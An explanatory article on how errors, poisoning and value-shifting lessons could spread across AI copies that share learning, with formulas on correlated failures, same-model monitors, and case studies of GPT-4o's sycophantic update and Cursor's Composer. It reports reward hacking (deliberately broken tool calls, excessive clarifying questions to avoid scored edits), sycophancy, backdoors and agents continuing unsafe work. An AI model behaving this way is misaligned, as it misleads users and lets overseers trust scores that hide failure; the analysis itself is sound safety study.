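# How errors and misaligned lessons could spread across AI copies that share what they learn

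## How do many copies of an AI system come to share what one has learned?

Pooled learning combines what many copies of an AI system have learned into one update that all of them receive. It is part of continual learning, the broader effort to build systems that keep learning after people start using them. Most AI models do not yet work this way. Their developers train, test and release them, then leave them unchanged until the next version. But some companies now sell systems that learn on the job, and some of these systems pass what one copy learns on to others, which can spread bad lessons as well as useful ones.

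Suppose a coding assistant works for a software firm whose release process includes a slow scan for known security flaws in third-party code. A programmer tells the assistant to skip the scan, which is reasonable there because another team runs the same scan every night. The work goes out sooner, the programmer accepts it, and the assistant's developer counts the session as a success. Overnight, the developer uses thousands of such successes to update the assistant. The next day, every copy skips the scan, including the copies that work for a hospital with no nightly scan.

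The assistant's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the weights that a developer can deploy or later restore. An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of the model, and many instances can run the same weights at once. A *fleet* is all the instances that receive the same updates. A *lesson*, such as "skip the scan" in this example, is any change in behaviour that a system draws from experience, whether it is stored in the weights or in a text file.

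A fleet of AI copies does not learn from ordinary use. An instance can adapt to what its user types, because earlier messages stay in its context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). But what it learns that way is lost when the conversation ends, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish this short-lived learning from learning that writes to an external store and learning that changes the weights. They describe a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is everything the system carries over from its past (weights, memories and earlier messages). In a frozen system z never changes, so every instance always has the same spread of answers to the same question.

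Lasting learning changes z, and it is pooled when many instances share some part of z. A company can instead keep a separate store, or even separate weights, for each user, in which case a bad lesson stays with the person who taught it.

### Four routes for a lesson

In the invented case, the lesson spread through *retraining*. The developer collects transcripts from many users, along with signs of how each session went, such as whether the user kept the code, complained or gave up. Software turns those signs into a *reward signal*, the score used to decide which behaviour to strengthen. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the developer saves the result as a new checkpoint and serves it to the whole fleet. The developer chooses how often to do this. A conventional release takes months, but Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can ship a retrained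 model every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

Only the developer can look for a lesson that spread this way, and only indirectly, by reading the transcripts that went in and testing the checkpoint that came out, because the weights contain no readable instruction such as "skip the scan". Removing the lesson is harder than finding it. Restoring yesterday's checkpoint also erases everything useful that the fleet has learned since. Removing only the one lesson would mean changing exactly the right weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nobody knows how to do that reliably.

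*Federated learning* also changes the common weights, but the training happens on users' own devices. Each phone or hospital server computes weight changes from its own data and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them and sends the result back to every device. The method appeals because of privacy, since the raw data never leave the device. But the developer cannot read the data behind a lesson, and if the scheme also masks each device's contribution, the developer sees only the combined total. A lesson can reach every device after a single round, although averaging dilutes anything that only one device has learned. Removing a lesson is at least as hard as with ordinary retraining, because no one holds the full data needed to train a clean replacement.

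With *shared memory*, one instance writes a note, a record or a skill file (written instructions for a task), and other instances load that text into their context before they start work. The model's weights do not change. Claude Managed Agents, a commercial service for running AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), includes a version of this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores of ordinary files that several agents can use at once, with different permissions. For example, a store for the whole organisation might be read-only, while each user's own store accepts new notes. The trade site i-SCOOP describes the same arrangement, with one read-only store of standards and conventions attached to many sessions.

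This can be the fastest route, because a note takes effect as soon as the next instance reads it. It is also the easiest to monitor and correct, because anyone with access can open the file. The service's audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, so it serves as a *provenance record*, a log of what went into an update. Customers can perform a *rollback*, returning the memory to an earlier state, or redact a single entry. A note also affects only the instances that use its store. Rakuten, one of the service's customers, describes its memory as confined to a workspace, so a bad note there could spread only among that company's agents, not to every copy of Claude.

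A note in shared memory can also draw on the work of several agents, through a scheduled process called dreaming. Dreaming reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns across agents and rewrites the shared memory accordingly. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the customer chooses whether the rewritten memory takes effect automatically or waits for a person to review it. A single note may summarize dozens of sessions. "Skip the scan" would then look like the whole team's settled practice, and a reviewer would have to go back through the sessions to find out that it started with one programmer.

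Finally, *reuse of outputs* can carry a lesson into a new model, where it can outlast the model that first learned it. Developers often train one model on another's answers, because good examples are expensive to get from people and cheap to get from a model. If the old assistant leaves out the scan in its worked examples, the new one learns to leave it out as well. The developer can read the examples and easily drop a bad one before training, but that may not be enough. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn in use, warns that developers also have to consider subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them. This route is usually slow, because the lesson doesn't spread until someone trains the next model. After that training, the lesson is stored in weights again, possibly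 those of a different company's model.

### Readable updates and opaque ones

The same essay sorts updates by two properties that matter more for safety than the route. An update is bounded if there is a limit to how far it can move the system from the checkpoint the developer tested before release, and unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far. It is readable if a person can see what it contains, and opaque otherwise. The essay treats both properties as matters of degree, and it rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. If the update is a bounded text file, an overseer can read that an agent's priorities have changed, notice the same odd note in many instances, and remove the memory if behaviour has moved too far. All of this becomes difficult when updates can change the weights without limit.

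Storing lessons as text is usually safer than storing them in weights, but there are exceptions. A memory store can grow too large for any human to review, and some designs store memories as raw neural activations instead of text. Some changes to weights, meanwhile, are easier to control. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, adds a small set of new weights to a model whose original weights stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, compares such an addition to a sticky note in a cookbook. Nobody can read the lessons in the added weights, but a developer can remove those weights, and their small number limits how much they can store.

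### Three kinds of bad lesson

The lesson "skip the scan" could enter a fleet by mistake, through an attack, or because a copy's priorities had changed. Some of these causes are harder to notice than others.

A *mistaken* lesson is a wrong conclusion from genuine experience. In the invented case, for example, advice that was right for one firm was wrong for the hospital. Faulty scoring also produces mistaken lessons. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Mistaken lessons are generally the most visible kind, because work goes wrong and somebody complains, but a skipped scan causes no visible problem until a flaw gets through.

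*Poisoning* means planting data, feedback or notes so that a system learns what an attacker wants. An attacker who wants hospitals to ship unscanned code could pose as many satisfied customers, or write that lesson directly into a shared file. Transformer cites this risk as an advantage of keeping weights frozen, since bad actors could easily talk a model into racism if it updated on every piece of user feedback. An attacker also has reason to hide the result, for example with a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, so that ordinary tests miss it.

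A *value-shifting* lesson changes what the system aims at, while the other kinds may change only how it does a job. If training keeps rewarding the assistant for work that customers accept quickly, it may come to favour quick acceptance over safe code in general, and neglect other safety steps besides the scan. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours. If the shift goes far enough, the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims the developer and the user did not ask for and would not endorse. This kind of lesson is probably the hardest to detect, because each action can look defensible on its own and the change shows only as a tendency over many tasks, some of them very different from those where the system learned it.

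Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that innocent use and deliberate manipulation can lead to the same failures, so the cause can't be identified from the behaviour alone. Their example of innocent use is a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. For manipulation, they describe an attacker who sends a string of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each of which shifts the system's refusals a little. An engineer who discovers that a whole fleet has stopped running scans would have to trace the lesson back to its origin before knowing whether to fix the scoring, look for an intruder or worry about the system's aims.

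### Why developers want it anyway

AI copies that don't keep learning after deployment make almost no lasting use of their experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that repeats a mistake on a user's code even after the user has corrected it a hundred times. If copies pooled what they learned, one user's correction could help everyone with a similar problem. Stephanie Chan's February 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, list spreading the effort of learning across instances among the reasons to want continual learning. An instance that learns only within its context loses what it learned when the context ends, and the next instance has to learn it again. Pooling can also reveal things that no single instance could have learned. Anthropic advertises dreaming as a way to find recurring mistakes and shared preferences that one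 agent cannot see.

The reported gains are large, at least for memory files. Rakuten's agents, which draw on memory from every session, make 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost. At Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming, as its agents remembered workarounds for awkward file types and tools. Some people expect far more from the full version. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" that could come without further progress in algorithms, because the AI would combine what all its copies learn on the job across the economy.

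### What is in use in December 2026

Companies use the word "learn" to describe different kinds of products. The weights of frontier models, the leading general-purpose models, stay fixed between releases. Developers may gather feedback, train and test a new version, and then release it, but telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database, according to Transformer.

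That account dates from early 2026, and other evidence from before and after it supports it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changes to weights after deployment as still under research. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning*, from November 2025, presents Hope, a model that modifies itself as it runs, as a proof of concept. In September 2026, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036, the most likely technical explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning.

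Cursor's coding model is the clear exception, because its shared weights can change several times a day. Grok 4.2 may be another. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reported Elon Musk's announcement in February 2026 that the model would improve every week based on real use and feedback. Weekly improvements can come from new weights, but they can also come from new instructions and tools around the old ones, so the announcement alone does not establish that copies of Grok share what they learn through their weights.

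Most of the new products use persistent memory. Dreaming launched on 6 May 2026 as a research preview, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that, unlike older methods that summarise a single conversation, it shares memories across agents. SpaceXSI, the company that makes Grok, lists its own products in *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). They include skills that users can build and share in May, a memory for its coding agent in September, and later that month Team Bots, which it sells as shared AI teammates "that learn as they work". *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicted that this sort of learning through written notes would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, and so far that looks right.

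Full pooled learning, in which all copies of a frontier model keep updating their shared weights from whatever each copy does, is still a forecast, and no frontier developer appears to have announced it. The evidence on how lessons spread therefore comes mostly from partial forms, such as frequent retraining and shared files. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public, because of the risks. The paper finds it more plausible that companies will keep such agents mostly in-house, for the hardest research problems, and sell tested snapshots of them. But it also expects openly released versions once the technique is widespread, and if those are much more capable than agents with bounded updates, companies that held back will have a reason to release such agents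 too.

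## Why is a shared error worse than many separate ones?

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 instances, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. On average, 100 fail per day. That average is the same whether the failures are independent or all come from one bad lesson, but the worst day is much worse when they share a cause.

Call the number of instances N, each one's chance of failing p, and the correlation between any two of them r. The correlation is 0 if one instance's failure is no guide to another's, and 1 if they always fail together. The mean number of failures is Np. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that mean, has two parts. Each instance contributes p(1 − p) on its own, and each ordered pair of instances contributes a further p(1 − p)r. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* gives the total as Np(1 − p) + N(N −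 1)p(1 − p)r, which is the same as:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

A fleet of 100,000 copies has almost ten billion ordered pairs, so even a slight correlation contributes far more to the variance than everything else does. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, for three values of r.

| Correlation (r) | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
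| 0.01 | 100 | about 316 |
| 1 | 100 | about 3,161 |

With no correlation, between 70 and 130 instances fail on nearly every day. With perfect correlation, the whole fleet fails at once on one day in 1,000, and nothing fails on the other days. The middle row could arise if, for example, about 90 instances failed every day for unrelated reasons and a shared fault also brought down a tenth of the fleet on one day in 1,000. Someone who watched that fleet for a year would have about a 70% chance of never seeing the shared fault, and could easily conclude that failures never rise far above 90 a day.

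Failures usually do more total harm when they happen together than when they are spread out over time. A support team that can repair 200 instances a day would almost never fall behind if failures were independent, but it would need 500 days to repair the whole fleet if every instance failed at once. In the meantime, customers would have no healthy copy to switch to. Banks have the same problem with loans. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) compares borrowers who default independently with borrowers who all depend on one underlying factor, and the common factor makes both very good and very bad years much more likely.

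One advantage of shared failures is that they are hard to miss when they have visible effects. If every copy of an assistant crashes on Tuesday morning, the developer will know by lunchtime, and one repair may fix them all. This advantage is lost when a failure gives no visible sign, as with the skipped security scan.

### Copies make poor checkers

A common safeguard is to have one or two AI systems check another's work. Suppose each checker misses 1% of dangerous code. If two checkers' misses are independent, both will miss the same piece of dangerous code once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01).

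Engineers have long known not to simply multiply failure rates when failures can share a cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes a simple correction called the beta-factor model. It splits each component's chance of failing, Q, into βQ, from causes that disable every component at once, and (1 − β)Q, from causes that affect only that component. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009. Both checkers then miss together 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011 of the time, 11 times as often as simple multiplication suggests. A third checker lowers this only to about 0.0010, whereas three independent checkers would all miss only once in a million.

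The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always hits every component. The Commission's manual notes that real shared failures often spare some components, and that the model tends to overstate the danger when there are more than three or four. For two checkers, the main question is what β should be. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, report that a widely used safety standard puts it between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units in safety equipment and between 1% and 10% for sensors. To find shared causes, he advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, software or procedures. Two instances running the same weights are about as similar as two checkers can be, so their β is probably higher than 10%.

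Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how similar the errors of copies are. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation r between two copies' errors was about 0.7. Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)r, the bracket from the variance formula, they found that ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies can't raise this number above 1/r, and going from 5 copies to 40 made no difference. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

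These were small models answering true-or-false questions, many about popular misconceptions. Larger models doing ordinary work might make more independent errors. But if β were near 0.7, two copies would both miss the same dangerous code about 7 times in 1,000, and the second check would catch less than a third of what the first missed.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. When Begin and colleagues compared models from different families, the correlation fell to about 0.4, which makes ten forecasters only as informative as a little over two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers far more models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from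 random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from its own company. This problem would be most severe if a developer used one copy to approve another's lessons, because the two copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

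Some of the reported agreement may be less alarming than it looks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if they both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if neither influences the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but a similar caveat applies, because any sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Why two checkers both failed makes little difference to the person relying on them, but it does affect the remedy, because a checker from another company won't help if the question is too hard for every model.

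Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends using monitors from a different model family. Anderson argues that when something in one instance's context causes it to misbehave, other instances of the same model are likely to follow. A monitor that shares their weights might follow too.

### What averaging removes

Pooling reduces some errors. Suppose 10,000 instances each learn from experience how long the same job takes, and each estimate is off by about ten minutes, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When the estimates are averaged, the random errors mostly cancel, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the pooled estimate is off by about a tenth of a minute.

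Suppose every instance also underestimates the job by two minutes because its timer stops before the security scan begins. The average of 10,000 estimates is still two minutes too low. Without pooling, this bias would be hard to spot in a single instance behind ten minutes of noise, and some instances would still overestimate. After pooling, the bias is 20 times as large as the remaining noise, and every instance acts on the same low estimate. The lesson also looks more trustworthy because it rests on 10,000 cases that seem to agree.

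Errors can also be partly shared. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), a paper on loan portfolios, shows that if n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²r + σ²(1 − r)/n. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.01, averaging 10,000 lessons cuts the typical error about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the errors were independent, and adding a million more lessons would barely reduce it further.

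So pooling protects a fleet fairly well against one programmer's odd habits, but it hardly helps when a reward signal scores every session wrong in the same way. Even the protection against odd habits is weaker than you would expect from the formula. Federated learning comes close to literally averaging what the copies learn, but ordinary retraining can teach a network to behave differently in rare situations without diluting that lesson. Dreaming may also turn a single session into a general rule.

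### One release or many contacts

If a new checkpoint contains a bad lesson, a single release gives an exact copy of it to every instance that runs the checkpoint. The lesson doesn't have to be persuasive, because an instance can't disregard its own weights as it could a note it reads.

Lessons spread much less easily when they pass from copy to copy through messages or files. Researchers describe this spread with the reproduction number R, borrowed from epidemiology, which *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) defines as the average number of other agents that one affected agent goes on to affect. If R is below 1, the lesson dies out. At R = 0.8, for example, a bad note would reach an average of five instances, including the first, however large the fleet was. At R = 2, it would spread through a fleet of 100,000 in about 16 rounds if affected instances could always find enough unaffected ones to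 pass it to.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) calculated that an idea with a chance p of taking hold at each meeting spreads exponentially only if each carrier meets more than 1/p others. An idea that convinces one reader in ten therefore needs more than ten readers per carrier. They tested this with agents that exchanged messages in pairs and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The ideas also changed as agents reworded them. After several meetings, praise for American technological dominance had become a remark about depending on Linux servers.

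This is reassuring, but R can change. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely started unsafe behaviour but often continued it. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions 0–5% of the time. When the researchers inserted half-finished unsafe work and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%, depending on the model. They tested a single handover under artificial conditions, so this doesn't show that such behaviour would keep spreading. They argue that a group gets out of control when agents pick up unsafe behaviour faster than they or their overseers correct it. Waiting may also make correction harder. In the simulations in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), a belief that had spread through a population was harder to remove than it would have been to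 keep out.

An error in shared memory can stay contained or spread widely, depending on who reads it. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of the agents affected by the middle of the run affected no others, while the top fifth caused 62% of the further cases. The extreme case is a file that every session loads before starting work. A bad line in that file reaches everyone who uses the store almost as surely as an error in a new checkpoint would.

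A release to everyone at once also leaves no time to learn from the first failures. In one example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, workers service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after servicing it. If they make a mistake on the first pump, they will probably find it before they repeat it on the third.

### The older argument about monoculture

Computer security researchers have worried about identical systems for decades. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the farming term "monoculture" for them, in 1997. He, Pfleeger and five other specialists made the idea famous with *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report about Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. They noted that the worms NIMDA and Slammer spread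 so quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Spare machines protect against random faults, they wrote, but not against an attack that can reach them all. They recommended diversity, much as a farmer might plant several crops. For an AI fleet, that could mean splitting it into pools that learn separately.

The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned against software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, so it was hardly neutral. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he felt vindicated three years later, when Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make it harder for worms to attack. The worms of 2003 had to travel from machine to machine, but in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, a faulty update to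 one security product crashed millions of Windows computers without any attacker.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared system can do harm even if it never breaks down and is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. The list comes from either the firm's own human evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm usually gets a fresh, useful opinion about who is best. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and is each firm's best option whatever the other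 does. Yet when both firms adopt it, they make worse hires on average than if both had used their own evaluators.

The effect requires the algorithm to be only somewhat better than the humans. If its list were perfect, sharing it would be ideal. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) worked out how much a hiring market can lose from this kind of effect and concluded that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem serious. The effect also depends on firms competing for the same people, and copies of a coding assistant mostly don't compete for anything.

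A shared error can badly hurt some individuals even if the average outcome doesn't get worse. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any careful reader would reject. If every firm used exactly the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview, and a good candidate whom the model misjudged would be rejected by every firm.

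### Don't copies share their flaws already?

Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights and so the same blind spots, which Begin and colleagues measured. One could argue that pooled learning adds little to a risk that people already accept.

But a frozen model's flaws are present when the developer tests it and don't change afterwards, so people can find them and work around them. Pooled learning keeps adding new ones. Suppose each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious bad lesson that testing misses. With two releases a year, the yearly chance of at least one such lesson is about 0.2%. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, it would be about 83%. This exaggerates the difference, since a small update changes less than a big one and is probably less likely to do serious damage. Still, each update would have to be hundreds of times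 safer than an ordinary release to keep the yearly risk the same.

Feedback may also make a model's answers more uniform. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model before and after training on people's preferences between answers, and found that the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80. If training on users' reactions has a similar effect, copies that learn this way could become worse at catching each other's errors over time. Nobody seems to have tested this in a deployed system.

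The best defense of pooling is that it spreads corrections as fast as mistakes. Copies that learned separately would have less in common, but 100,000 of them might each have to make the same error before learning to avoid it. Pooling would then lower p while raising r. If it cut each copy's daily chance of failing from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 but made all the copies fail together, the average would fall from 100 failures a day to 10, and the entire fleet would fail on the same day about once in 27 years. That would be an excellent trade for an assistant that drafts emails, but it might be a terrible one for an assistant that approves code for hospitals, depending on how soon somebody notices the failure and whether the developer can undo the damage.

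## How does a mistaken lesson reach every copy?

OpenAI and Cursor have described three cases in which training taught a model something nobody intended, though none involved full pooled learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users after the company retrained it partly on their ratings. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, several times a day, and through this retraining the model learned to avoid difficult work. Several OpenAI models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which began with a reward signal that OpenAI had designed and probably spread further through reuse of the models' outputs.

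### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Over 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

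OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff first train a model to imitate good example answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if they score highly on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

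Adding a new signal can change which answers training favours, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 2 points more than a flattering answer on the main signal, so training favours the correction. If the flattering answer then gets 3 extra points from a thumbs-up signal, it leads by 1 point and training favours flattery instead.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a user's false belief. For a gentle push, p changes by about:

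βp(1 − p)(average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The model therefore becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and less sycophantic if they score lower. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that is confident about the facts changes very little.

Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions and scored them with publicly available reward models, which predict what people will prefer. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so a reward that improves a model's honesty on most questions can still damage it on a large minority.

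They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since someone with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### Why the checks passed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare its results with the old version's. The new version, which staff called HH, did better than the other candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each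 day.

The A/B tests measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, preferences between answers, and usage. The new signal had rewarded nearly the same things in training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to pass, and testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Hands-on testing was a better guide than the user data. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI maintains that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. "Tone" and "sycophancy" may have been two names for the same complaint. Either way, OpenAI gave the favourable user data more weight than its own experts' warning.

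Users began complaining publicly almost immediately. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems across the service. The flattering version had been everyone's default for about three days.

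However, the rollback did not remove the fault. It restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. This was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just described as too sycophantic. Restoring an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not replace GG with a markedly less validating default, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Nobody can assign those cases to a particular checkpoint, but they suggest that the problem was serious and lasted longer than three days. A rollback removes a lesson only if the developer has, and is willing to use, a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

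### How Composer learned to avoid work

GPT-4o's update was an occasional event. Cursor retrains on users' reactions as a matter of routine, and it began with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

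0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Composer has a harder job because it edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor retrains Composer on billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint, tests the new checkpoint, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Speed matters because the training method works best on data from the model being trained, and older data would make it easier to reinforce a behaviour too strongly.

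In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, but they can add up because the company can repeat the process several times a day.

The same process taught Composer two ways of avoiding a bad score. Tab's designers had deliberately set a reward of zero for doing nothing, while Composer's designers had created similar options by accident.

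One mistaken lesson that Cursor's Composer model learned was to write broken tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a format that other software can process. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call before training on the rest, so Composer received a negative reward for attempting a hard task and failing, but no reward, positive or negative, for writing a malformed call. Training made failed attempts less likely, and broken calls became more common on tasks where Composer would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, although the scoring rule could produce them without any planning by Composer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

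Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. This fault was harder to recognise, because a good assistant does ask when instructions are unclear, and any single question might look like sensible caution. But nothing in the reward function discouraged asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

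Frequent updates make this kind of drift easy to miss. Suppose a model asks a question instead of making an edit in 20% of sessions, and each update multiplies the odds of asking by 1.1. The first update raises the share to about 21.6%, which could easily pass a test for significant regressions. After a week of updates every five hours, the share would be about 85%. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one might never see a worrying change, but a comparison with last week's checkpoint would show it.

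### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better.

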